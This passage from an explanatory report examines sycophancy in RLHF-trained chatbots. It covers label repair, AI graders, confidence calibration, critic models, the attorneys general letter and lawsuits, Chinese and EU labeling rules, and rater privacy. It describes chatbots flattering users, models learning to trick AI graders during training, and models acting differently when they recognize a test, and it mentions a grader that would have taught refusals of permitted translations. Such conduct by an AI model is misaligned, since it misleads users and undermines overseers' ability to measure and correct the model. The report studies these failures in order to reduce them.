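That experiment is the best evidence for relabeling. It worked because the refusal should have won in nearly every comparison. Whether an answer should agree, however, depends on whether the user is correct, so a laboratory that flipped every comparison won by an agreeing answer would teach its reward model to contradict users who are right. To correct labels that reward flattery, someone who can establish the facts has to review the suspicious pairs one at a time, which is slow but feasible for a thousand pairs.

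Dropping suspect comparisons costs less than correcting their labels. Gao and colleagues found that filtering out low-confidence preferences helped against some types of random error, while stronger regularization, which restrains how far training changes the model, generally didn't. Like gold items, though, confidence is a poor guide to shared bias, because a biased reward model will be confident in comparisons that favor flattery, and the filter will keep them. Correcting a bad comparison also teaches the reward model to prefer the honest answer in that case, which deleting it does not.

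Curating data to remove one fault can produce the opposite fault. Fein and colleagues tested newer reward models whose developers had curated the training data to remove the old preference for long answers. Several of these models penalized length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

Reweighting keeps every comparison but makes some count less in training. In the example with 1,000 matched pairs, giving each of the 580 wins for agreement a weight of 0.72 would balance them against the 420 losses. None of the studies above tested this. Reweighting has the same weakness as crude relabeling if the laboratory applies the weight to all wins for agreement, including those where the user was right.

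Fein and colleagues instead adjusted the reward model, by finding a direction in its internal numbers that corresponded to a bias and subtracting it. This reduced the biases about length and uncertainty with little loss of overall accuracy. It failed for sycophancy, because any change that lowered the reward for agreeing with users who were wrong also lowered it for agreeing with users who were right, or caused other problems. The model seems to store the two kinds of agreement together, so better training examples are probably more promising than a simple correction afterward.

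If raters were following a bad rule, such as one that penalizes "preachy" answers, the natural remedy is to rewrite the rating instructions, though this won't correct comparisons the laboratory already has. The evidence that rewriting helps is indirect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed that the wording of a question can shift people's choices, but they tested this in a driving game, and the choices didn't always shift as intended. A laboratory can test a new rule on a small scale by randomly assigning raters to the old or new instructions and running the opinion swap on both groups.

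Whichever repair the laboratory chooses, it should test the result on pairs that were not used in the repair. As in the tests of retrained raters, the user should be right in some of those pairs, in case the reward model has begun to give low scores to answers that rightly agree with the user.

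## Can AI graders take over from trained raters?

AI graders can take over most of the scoring, and OpenAI and Anthropic already use them to measure sycophancy and train against it. But someone still has to decide what counts as sycophancy, and a lab can check a grader only by comparing its scores with judgments the lab trusts. Trained raters will therefore probably score fewer answers, and each of their judgments will affect far more of the training.

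### From written criteria to a reward

An AI grader is a language model that receives written criteria, a conversation and an answer to score. It returns a number, such as the probability that the answer breaks a rule, and the training algorithm uses that number as part of the reward. For the amoxicillin question, one criterion might be "The answer accepts the user's false claim." A good grader might return 0.95 for the flattering answer and 0.02 for the one that corrects the user.

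Anthropic researchers did much to establish the approach with *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022). They had a model criticize and rewrite its own answers to harmful prompts, following a short list of principles, and then trained it on the rewrites. Next, a model used the principles to pick the less harmful of two answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on its choices. Crowdworkers still supplied the choices about helpfulness, where flattery is most likely to be mistaken for good service.

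Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI developed Rule-Based Rewards in 2024, partly because imprecise instructions had led raters to reward the wrong answers. They broke each safety policy into small statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as whether it apologizes or judges the user. A grader estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

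$$r_{\text{total}} = r + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $r$ comes from an ordinary reward model and $w_i$ is the weight of each statement. On a measure that combines safety with willingness to answer harmless requests, the method scored 97.1, against 91.7 for training on human feedback. The researchers had labeled about 500 answers by hand to tune the grader's prompts.

OpenAI built the method for refusals, but the same arithmetic works for flattery. Suppose the ordinary reward is 0.85 higher for the flattering amoxicillin answer than for the correction, and accepting a false claim has a weight of −1. If the grader gives a 0.95 probability that the flattering answer accepts the claim and a 0.02 probability that the correction does, the penalty shifts the gap by 0.93 and puts the correction ahead by 0.08. With $\beta = 10$ and even starting odds, 31 percent of answers would still flatter. Doubling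 the weight would reduce that to fewer than one in 10,000. This is a version of the penalty that Shapira and colleagues proposed, with an AI grader as the detector, so it depends heavily on the grader recognizing flattery.

### Sycophancy scores in system cards

A system card is a laboratory's report on its tests of a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company changed its approach to sycophancy after the GPT-4o update. Changing the system prompt had been quick, but OpenAI says this affects answers less than further training does. For GPT-5, it scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. OpenAI doesn't say there what assigned the score, but it was almost certainly a model, because people couldn't score as many answers as training generates.

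On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69 percent less common among free users of the fast model than with GPT-4o, and 75 percent less common among paying users. The traffic figures are more persuasive because they come from a random sample of real answers. They would be stronger if OpenAI had said whether the same grader measured the improvement and supplied the reward, because a model can learn to score well with one grader without seeming equally honest to anyone else.

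OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of a related problem, emotional reliance, in which simulated users hold long conversations that change with the model's replies. This lets a grader catch a model that behaves well on the first turn but gives in on the eighth. GPT-6 Astra did better on this test than OpenAI's comparison model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Claude Opus 5 in tests of user wellbeing.

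OpenAI warns that older published scores are generally not comparable with new ones because its policies, graders and datasets change. Scores from different cards therefore don't reliably show a trend.

### What a grader found in a million conversations

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a more detailed example of an AI grader. The researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and used software to pick out about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly.

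It found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12 percent of the total, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones. In a typical failure, Claude agreed that someone's partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations where the user pushed back and in 9 percent of the others, and users pushed back most often about relationships.

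The researchers turned these patterns into invented relationship problems for training. Claude wrote two answers to each, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well they followed the company's constitution, its published account of how Claude should behave. The researchers then tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. This test is demanding because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said already. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it was also less sycophantic on other subjects.

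Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the improvement, since much else had changed between the models. The test conversations may also have favored the newer model, because they were ones its predecessors had handled badly. A model with different weaknesses would do better on them even if it flattered people just as often overall.

The percentages themselves depend on the grader's error rates. Suppose it catches 80 percent of sycophantic conversations and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. If the true rate is $p$, the observed rate is

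$$0.80\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)$$

With these hypothetical error rates, an observed 9 percent would mean a true rate of about 5 percent, while an observed 25 percent would mean about 27 percent. This is why a low overall figure needs more checking than a high one. Anthropic staff checked a small subset by hand, using conversations that users had given them permission to read.

### Why a laboratory would want graders

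The study would have been close to impossible with human raters. Reading 38,000 conversations would have taken months of labor, and users had told Claude about their marriages and debts. Anthropic used automated graders partly to protect these users' privacy.

AI graders also make it much easier to change the rules. A company can edit the criteria and rescore all the old answers, instead of retraining its raters and sorting out ratings made under the old instructions. Unlike human raters, graders don't get tired, rush to earn more per hour, or leave for another supplier. They apply the same criteria from the first answer to the last, but like human raters, they can be consistently wrong.

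Graders may also notice more than people do on some tasks. For GPT-5, OpenAI built a grader that searched the web for factual errors in answers, then had people judge the same claims independently. The grader and the people agreed 75 percent of the time. Staff inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to be better at identifying errors. This is encouraging for cases like the antibiotics question, where flattery involves a false claim that someone can look up, but it is less relevant to judging whether a poem deserves its praise.

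### Where graders go wrong

AI graders are trained on human writing and often on human ratings, so they can have the same biases as human raters. A preference for longer answers is the best-documented example. HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, awards points for meeting written criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 3,818 characters, and the correction reduced its score from 57.2 to 51.8. GPT-6 Astra's answers were shorter, and its score fell by only 3.5 points, from 68.2 to 64.7. Criteria for sycophancy could have a similar loophole. If one criterion is "mentions a weakness", an answer could meet it with one mild criticism after ten undeserved compliments.

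A grader may also miss the same faults as the model it scores. Claude models graded Claude both in the study of personal guidance and in the training that followed. If they all tend to mistake a certain kind of flattery for tactful reassurance, the scores will be too high both before and after training. A grader from another company would be a more independent check, though it may have been trained on much of the same text.

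OpenAI warns that models may learn during training to trick fallible graders, because successful tricks earn a high reward. An AI grader can be persuaded in the same way as the human evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments, and a model in training can try far more arguments on it than anyone could try on a person.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, where an AI judge concluded in 43 percent of automated audits that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behavior. OpenAI has a similar problem.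 *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by thezvi, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than the older GPT-6 Astra.

None of these figures is specifically about sycophancy. But if a model flatters people less when it suspects a test, sycophancy scores from invented conversations will be too low. I trust samples of ordinary traffic more, because they give the model less reason to suspect a test.

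### Letting the grader pass

A laboratory can choose which of an AI grader's verdicts to accept. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) accepts a verdict only when the grader's confidence is high enough, and otherwise passes the comparison to a stronger model. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the comparison stays unjudged.

This works only if the grader's confidence matches how often it agrees with people. When GPT-4 Turbo judged pairs of chatbot answers, its confidence differed from its rate of agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average, mostly because it was too confident. Researchers got a better measure by showing the model five choices from one human rater and asking it to judge a new pair, then repeating this with examples from four other raters. If the five simulated raters disagree, confidence is low. This method reduced the average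 gap to about 10 points.

The method then sets a confidence threshold $\lambda$ that provides a guarantee:

$$P(\text{grader agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \geq \lambda) \geq 1-\alpha$$

Here "people" means the majority of human raters, and $\alpha$ is the disagreement rate the laboratory will tolerate. To find the threshold $\lambda$, the laboratory needs a calibration set of a few hundred comparisons that people have already judged. It starts with a very high threshold and gradually lowers it. At each step, it calculates how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be and stops before that figure exceeds $\alpha$.

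For example, suppose the laboratory tolerates 10 percent disagreement. At one threshold, the grader judges 200 comparisons and disagrees with people on 12, or 6 percent. With 90 percent confidence, the true rate is at most about 8.8 percent, so the threshold passes. At a lower threshold, the grader judges 300 comparisons and disagrees on 27, or 9 percent. This is below the limit, but the true rate could be as high as 11.5 percent, so the laboratory keeps the higher threshold.

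Jung and colleagues tested the method on the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' project, with 500 comparisons for calibration and a target of 90 percent agreement. The method met the target in 90.8 percent of 1,000 runs, but judged only 55.7 percent of the comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo never met the target when it judged every comparison. On a set of Chatbot Arena conversations with a lower target of 80 percent, the method judged 79.1 percent of comparisons, and two cheaper models judged most of those.

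A laboratory could send the unjudged comparisons to trained raters, which in the summary experiment would have meant about 4,400 of every 10,000. The researchers also found that the method tended to abstain where people saw the choice as subjective, so the raters would get many of the cases that most need discussion.

The guarantee has a serious gap for sycophancy because it covers only agreement with people, who sometimes prefer flattery. A grader calibrated on the votes of Chatbot Arena's visitors could reproduce their preference for being agreed with when they are wrong about a moral question, and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also applies only on average, so a grader can meet it and still have the kind of rare fault that a spot check of a rater's batch can miss.

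The calibration set also has to resemble the comparisons the grader will judge. Training changes the chatbot's answers, perhaps toward ones that exploit the grader, so a lab needs new human judgments as training proceeds.

### Critics that help raters

Another approach is to have a model point out what the rater might have missed, but leave the verdict to her. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors inserted mistakes into programs ChatGPT had written and described those mistakes, which gave the researchers examples with known errors. The researchers then used RLHF to train a model, CriticGPT, to critique code.

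Raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time on naturally occurring mistakes. The model also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless, but it reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, which is a good argument for keeping people involved.

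A rater can often run code to see whether the critic is right, which she can't do with personal advice. But the approach seems well suited to catching factual errors hidden by flattery. A critic could tell the rater that the café plan leaves out \$4,000 of rent before the compliments sway her. OpenAI has since used one instance of a model to list every factual claim in an answer and another to look each one up and mark it true, false or unsure. It used this to grade GPT-5, but the marked list would also save a rater most of the time she now spends checking facts.

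Raters may simply defer to the critic. A laboratory can measure this by occasionally showing them a critique it knows is wrong. It could also have them record a first choice before they see the critique, as it might before a discussion with colleagues.

### The work that remains

People still have to write the criteria, which is difficult for sycophancy. Suppose a grieving woman asks Claude whether a robin on her windowsill was a sign from her mother, and Claude warmly says that it may have been. Readers will disagree about whether that is flattery or respect for her faith. The 38 percent figure for spirituality depends on how a grader treats such cases, and more computing power cannot resolve that disagreement.

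Some criteria need specialists. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. AI graders then checked the updated model's answers against OpenAI's policy.

The second job is to label the reference set, the human judgments a laboratory uses to check its grader. A random sample is a poor choice when sycophancy is rare. If 5 percent of conversations are sycophantic, a random sample of 400 will include about 20 sycophantic ones. A grader that catches 16 of those 20 has a measured detection rate of 80 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent. Anthropic's grader found sycophancy in a quarter of relationship conversations, so a sample of 400 of those would include about 100 cases and give a much narrower range for that subject.

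The raters who label this set need the best training a laboratory can offer, because the grader may repeat their mistakes millions of times. They should work without seeing the grader's output. They also should not secretly use a chatbot, because the laboratory would then be checking one model against another.

Finally, people have to resolve cases where the grader's scores conflict with the reference set or with common sense. When OpenAI investigated a score of 0.868 for hateful content in its tests of GPT-5.5, it found that users had asked for translations of hateful text, which the company's policies allow. Using that score as a training reward would have taught the model to refuse legitimate translations.

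When an AI grader and a human rater disagree, the person who settles the dispute shouldn't know which verdict came from the grader, since a laboratory that has invested in automation has a reason to favor the grader. The laboratory should then add the decision to the criteria and the reference set, so that the next version of the grader is tested on the same case.

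## What do laws, regulators and standards require?

Among China, the EU and the United States, only China appears to have a law that requires companies with public chatbots to write rules for their raters, train them and spot-check their work. That law doesn't single out flattery. US officials have demanded training on flattery, but in a letter that isn't legally binding. Several states have since sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's agreeable answers, and public accounts of those cases hardly mention the raters who helped shape them.

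### The letter of December 2025

The letter came from 42 attorneys general (2025), the chief legal officers of 38 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories. It was dated December 9 and addressed to Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Perplexity, xAI and five companies best known for companion chatbots. Eleven of the 13 recipients have California addresses, but California's attorney general is not on the list of signatories published by Inside Investigator.

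The first of the letter's 16 demands is that each company develop policies on "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and give "mandatory training to all persons that provide RLHF" on those policies.

The attorneys general justify this by writing that RLHF is known to encourage answers that match users' beliefs over truthful ones. They cite the 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues and OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew. This general claim is stronger than the evidence supports, since the public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favored honesty on most questions. The attorneys general also make a narrower claim, that too much weight on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data can make a chatbot more sycophantic, which is close to what OpenAI concluded.

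The letter's definition of sycophancy also mentions raters, saying that a model may "exploit quirks in the human evaluators" instead of giving better answers. Its definition of a delusional output is much broader, covering anything false or likely to mislead the user, including answers in which the chatbot presents itself as human. Taken literally, this definition includes a wrong date for a battle. A company that followed the wording would have to train its raters to judge accuracy in general, not only to recognize flattery.

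The demand doesn't specify how long the training should last, whether raters must pass a test, or how often they should repeat it, so a ten-minute video would arguably satisfy it. Nobody has yet shown that such training works, but it's still reasonable to ask for, partly because it's cheap. Paying 10,000 raters \$50 an hour to take an eight-hour course would cost \$4 million, plus the cost of teaching it.

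### Who counts as a person who provides RLHF?

The requirement clearly covers contractors who compare answers, whether the laboratory or a supplier pays them. But the law firm Fox Rothschild summarized it for clients as "mandatory training for employees". A company that relied on this summary could train its own staff and leave most of its raters untrained.

A literal reader might include every user who clicks thumbs-up, because the attorneys general give thumbs data as an example of how RLHF can have too much influence. They probably didn't intend that, since ChatGPT has more than 900 million users and a five-minute course for each would take 75 million hours. A company could also argue that users only supply data and that the company does the RLHF.

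Leaving users out would remove the feedback that OpenAI suspected of contributing to problems with its GPT-4o update, but a company could instead give users' clicks less weight in training. A note beside the button asking people to rate accuracy as well as tone would be easy to add, but few users would probably read it.

The wording also fits AI graders badly, because it covers only people. A laboratory that replaced most of its raters with AI graders would have fewer people to train. The staff who write the graders' criteria may not "provide RLHF" in the ordinary sense, though each of their decisions can affect millions of scores. A company trying to fulfil the purpose of the demand would train them first.

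### Executives, training data and complaints

Three other demands affect how a company manages its raters. The seventh is that companies name executives responsible for sycophancy and tie employees' and leaders' performance measures to safety outcomes as well as growth or revenue. If a rating rule penalized honest corrections, outsiders would then know which executives were responsible.

The ninth includes a demand that companies publicize "specific, documented changes to training data, fine-tuning, and evaluation frameworks" after they detect sycophantic outputs. A promise to "improve training" wouldn't be enough; a company that had removed a reward based on user clicks, for example, would have to disclose that change. But the duty applies only after someone has noticed sycophancy in the chatbot's answers, so a company that found a preference for flattery in its ratings before training on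 them could fix it without telling anyone.

The thirteenth calls for reporting channels and protections for employees or contractors who raise concerns about sycophancy. This heading would cover a rater who objects to a bad rule, but the two details under it are less helpful to her. One concerns channels for "user complaints", and the other is a request that companies simplify existing protections.

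That mismatch can be traced to a list that three former federal officials published at Georgetown Law (2025) five weeks earlier. Many of the demands closely follow the list, and its item on contractors has the same odd details. A separate item on the list would help raters more. It recommends telling staff and contractors how to report safety concerns to regulators, including state attorneys general, without retaliation. The attorneys general did not adopt it, although it would have directed complaints to their own offices.

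The attorneys general added rater training themselves, since it isn't on the Georgetown list. But they left out a recommendation to audit training data "for implicit or explicit rewards for agreement or flattery". Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (August 2025), by the same group, had already suggested asking companies whether they had run such an audit and how they separate measures of accuracy from measures of user satisfaction during training.

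The omission is the letter's biggest weakness on this subject, because data can reward flattery even when every rater passes the checks. The attorneys general want independent audits only of the finished models. Such an audit can show that a chatbot flatters people without showing whether the raters, user clicks or something else caused it.

### What legal force does the letter have?

Attorneys general can sue under their states' existing laws, but their letters don't create new ones. The attorneys general wrote that companies "should" make the changes, asked them to confirm by January 16, 2026, and warned that failing to add adequate safeguards "may violate our respective laws".

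They name four existing kinds of duty: to warn users of risks, to avoid marketing defective products, to refrain from unfair or deceptive practices, and to protect children's privacy online. None of these specifically requires companies to train raters. To win a case, a state would have to prove, for example, that the chatbot was defective or that the company had misled people about its safety. Poor rater training could be evidence of carelessness, but it would be unlikely to decide the case alone.

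The letter may still matter in court, because a company that received it will find it harder to argue that it wasn't warned. A company's own promise could be easier to enforce than the letter's demand. If a company announced that all its raters take a course on sycophancy but didn't give it to those who work through suppliers, a state could call the announcement deceptive.

Relying on old laws also had a political advantage. That same week, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to evaluate state AI laws and eliminate those it considered too burdensome, with an exception for child safety, Inside Investigator reported. Laws against deceiving consumers are a less obvious target because they aren't specific to AI.

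### What happened after the deadline

None of the 13 companies appears to have published a reply about training its raters. In December 2025, OpenAI told The Epoch Times that it was reviewing the letter and shared the attorneys general's concerns, according to California Insider's *Tech Companies Should Curb Sycophantic and Delusional AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*. OpenAI described its work on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress but didn't mention raters. Microsoft declined to comment. The Pennsylvania Attorney General had asked the companies to schedule meetings with his office and New Jersey's, so some may have made commitments in private.

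In November 2026, *42 Attorneys General sent letter to artificial intelligence companies*, from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, listed no further action on the letter itself, but several states had by then started investigations or gone to court.

Kentucky acted first, suing Character.AI, one of the letter's recipients, in January 2026. It alleged that the company's chatbots encouraged suicide and self-injury and that the products were defective, according to The Indian Express' *Character.AI chatbots urged users to self-harm, Kentucky lawsuit alleges*.

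Florida followed on June 1, suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) mentions the raters only briefly when explaining how ChatGPT learns, stating that training "initially consisted of supervised learning and reinforced learning from human trainers". It describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI designed to draw users into longer conversations and more expensive subscriptions.

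This theory differs from the one in the letter, which Florida had also signed. In the letter, the attorneys general wrote that feedback can make a chatbot sycophantic in ways its developer did not intend. Better-trained raters are part of the remedy for accidental sycophancy, but if a company wanted an agreeable chatbot, training raters in its policies could make things worse. The rating instructions would then be among the most useful documents for a state to obtain.

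Florida's evidence comes from conversations rather than ratings. The Florida Attorney General cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 chats in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio proves little by itself, because users may be right far more often than wrong. In a second, more telling example, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. A former OpenAI safety researcher examined his chats and found that ChatGPT had flattered him in 91 percent of its messages.

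On June 12, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a group of states. A subpoena is a formal demand for documents that, unlike the December letter, a company can't ignore. Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026) lists user engagement, deep learning models and internal company policies among the subpoena's subjects. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal, adds sycophancy. Those categories could include rating instructions and training materials for raters, though no published account confirms this.

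Harvey (2026) writes in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* that the same 42-member coalition was behind both the letter and the subpoena. The number matches, but other reports don't confirm that the members are the same. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* that OpenAI said it would respond "constructively".

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, each in its own courts. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), their common allegation is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Montana and West Virginia had signed the December letter, but Arizona, Kansas and Nebraska had not.

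Arizona's case comes closest to addressing ratings. Its complaint accuses OpenAI of concealing features that make ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. A press release quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026) refers to "a trained tendency toward agreement" that overwhelms safety guardrails. To prove that, Arizona would need evidence of how OpenAI trained the model, and the preference data would be an obvious source.

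OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. The states want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT operates, and Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that no court has found their allegations to be true.

A settlement is a likely way for rater training to become a legal duty in the United States, if it ever does, because the two sides can agree on detailed practices that no statute mentions. States have recently shown that they can win large settlements. *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* (Whitford and Miller, 2026) reports that Meta settled claims by 52 attorneys general about social media and children in August 2026, and that Colorado's attorney general said that day that chatbots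 "pose a comparable concern". Arab News values the settlement at \$18 billion.

New state laws seem less likely to address raters. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) recommends chatbot legislation that targets design features and requires transparency. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a 2026 bill covering age checks, risk assessments, content, privacy and audits. Rater training isn't among the main provisions in either document.

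### China regulates the labeling itself

China regulated this work more than two years before the US letter. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023, and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 8 covers data labeling done while developing generative AI, and the term "data labeling" is broad enough to include choosing between two answers.

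Under Article 8, the company that provides the service has to do three things:

- write labeling rules that are clear, specific and workable
- assess the quality of the labeling, and check a sample of it for accuracy
- give labeling staff the necessary training, make them more aware of the law, and supervise their work

Article 19 adds enforcement through inspections, during which a company must explain its labeling rules to the authorities, along with the sources, size and types of its training data. US laboratories have no comparable general duty to show their rating instructions to a regulator.

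The government also publishes more detailed technical standards. GB/T 45674-2025, on the security of data labeling for generative AI, took effect on November 1, 2025, and covers labeling platforms, rules, staff and checks. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it isn't binding in the way Article 8 is.

An earlier document from the same standards committee, TC260-003 of February 2024, indicates what Chinese officials expect. Companies should train and test labelers themselves, qualify those who pass, and retrain and retest them periodically. They can suspend or withdraw the qualification. The person who labels data shouldn't also review it within the same task, and labelers should have enough time for each item. The document is nominally voluntary, but it has some practical force because companies assess themselves against it when they register a public chatbot.

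TC260-003 sets separate requirements for functional labeling, which teaches a model to do its job, and safety labeling. Rules for functional labeling should produce data that is truthful, accurate, objective and diverse, and reviewers should spot-check every batch. For safety labeling, a reviewer should approve every item.

Several of these requirements would help against flattery. An answer telling a user that antibiotics cure colds would break a rule about accuracy, and a rater with enough time can check the claim. The requirements are much less effective against praise that is merely excessive, or against a slight tendency to agree with users across the whole dataset. Rater training in China also has a partly political purpose, because the Interim Measures require services to uphold "core socialist values". Learning those rules well may help a rater spot banned opinions without helping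 them spot flattery.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act sets detailed duties for data labeling, but only for high-risk systems. These are mainly systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, and AI in some regulated products. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because people ask it for advice.

For high-risk systems, Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires suitable practices for preparing data, including annotation and labeling. Providers must examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 17 requires a provider's quality management system to include procedures for labeling, and Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe them. Under the 2026 amendments, these duties apply from December 2027 for the high-risk uses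 listed in the Act and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

If a company builds a hiring tool on a chatbot and uses raters to compare the tool's assessments of applicants, it would have to document how the raters worked and check their choices for bias, for example against older applicants. If the raters also preferred answers that flattered the recruiter, Article 10 would clearly apply only if this preference led to one of the harms it lists.

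A separate part of the Act covers the models behind general chatbots. Article 53 and Annex XI require their developers to document the training methods and the type, origin and curation of the data, and to publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. None of these rules requires developers to train raters or to audit preference data for flattery.

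Even as adopted in 2024, Article 4 of the EU AI Act was a poor basis for requiring rater training. It required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff, and others working on their behalf, knew enough about AI. But it covered people who deal with "the operation and use of AI systems", and a contractor who picks the better of two draft answers is helping to build a system. The European Commission proposed weakening the article in November 2025.

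### Voluntary guidance

Companies can go further by following voluntary standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* in July 2024. The profile suggests documenting details about a model, including its "RLHF approaches" and the quality of its data. It also warns about people relying too much on chatbots or becoming emotionally entangled with them. It does not specify what raters should learn.

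ISO/IEC 5259, an international series of standards on data quality for machine learning, has a part on processes that includes guidance on organizing the labeling of training data. A buyer could make this guidance binding on a supplier by writing it into their contract. Because the guidance has to suit every kind of machine learning, it gives little help with the judgments chatbot raters make, such as whether praise for a poem is excessive.

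The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, has guidelines that focus more on the workers. They call for pay above the local living wage, a pilot before the main project, workers suited to the task, tested instructions or training materials, and regular ways for workers to communicate with the people who assign the work. The pilot is especially relevant to flattery, because a laboratory could discover, before raters have judged 100,000 comparisons, that they read a rule against "preachy" answers as a rule against correcting users.

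### When raters read real conversations

Better checks on sycophancy can conflict with privacy. Real conversations show how a chatbot treats someone who has spent an hour explaining why her sister is to blame, but reading them can expose private details, which invented prompts avoid. For Project Lily, the rating work that Cox revealed, contractors read real ChatGPT conversations.

The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI first runs the conversations through what it calls a Privacy Filter, which is supposed to remove names, addresses, emails and phone numbers. OpenAI acknowledged to Cox that the filter can miss "uncommon identifying information or content with personal significance in context", particularly in short conversations. Contractors can also see summaries of a user's past chats, which can include location information.

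Removing names often isn't enough to make someone anonymous. Suppose a user writes that she is the only vet on a small island and is leaving her husband, who runs the ferry. A filter might find no name, address or number to delete, yet anyone from the island would recognize her. Removing both jobs would protect her better, but it might leave the rater unable to judge whether ChatGPT's advice about staying on the island was honest or merely soothing.

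Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data still counts as personal if someone could reasonably be expected to identify the individual from it. If Project Lily includes conversations from people in the EU, OpenAI therefore can't treat every filtered chat as anonymous. It would need a legal basis for reviewing the chats and would have to tell users why it reviews them and what kinds of recipients get their data. Its contracts with suppliers that handle the data on its behalf would have to bind their reviewers to confidentiality. Health details, which are common in chatbot conversations, have extra protection.

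The weak point seems to be how users are told that people may read their conversations. In some of the conversations Cox examined, users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they said confidential. When he asked whether OpenAI had ever told users that human contractors might read their prompts, the company didn't answer directly. After publication, it pointed him to a page stating that people may review content to "improve model performance". One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably wouldn't imagine "some contractor somewhere" analyzing their conversations.

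The setting that makes chats eligible for review is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts and off for business and education accounts. Turning it off doesn't protect earlier conversations. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve Claude, but only for users who have opted in. Requiring users to opt in gives clearer consent but a less representative sample, since people who discuss their marriages may be less willing to share their chats. A laboratory could reduce that problem by asking permission for individual conversations.

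A US federal rule requires online services to get parental consent before knowingly collecting personal information from a child under 13. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knows such children use ChatGPT and doesn't get that consent. If that's true, contractors could read conversations that the company shouldn't have collected.

Each extra company that handles the work needs to keep the data secure. OpenAI recruits some of Project Lily's reviewers through a firm called Crossing Hurdles and pays them through Mercor. Meta ended its relationship with Mercor in April 2026 after a data breach. According to Cox, the breach had no connection to Project Lily.

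### What companies disclose about raters

Most of what outsiders know about Project Lily came from a leak because companies have few legal duties to describe their raters and rarely volunteer the information. In 2023, the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, scored ten developers on 100 questions about what they disclosed. Seven of the questions concerned the people who create or label data, including their wages, locations, instructions and legal protections. The developers earned about 17 percent of the available points on those seven.

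The average score for overall disclosure then rose to 58 out of 100 in the 2024 edition and fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition. The researchers revised the questions between those two editions, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test.

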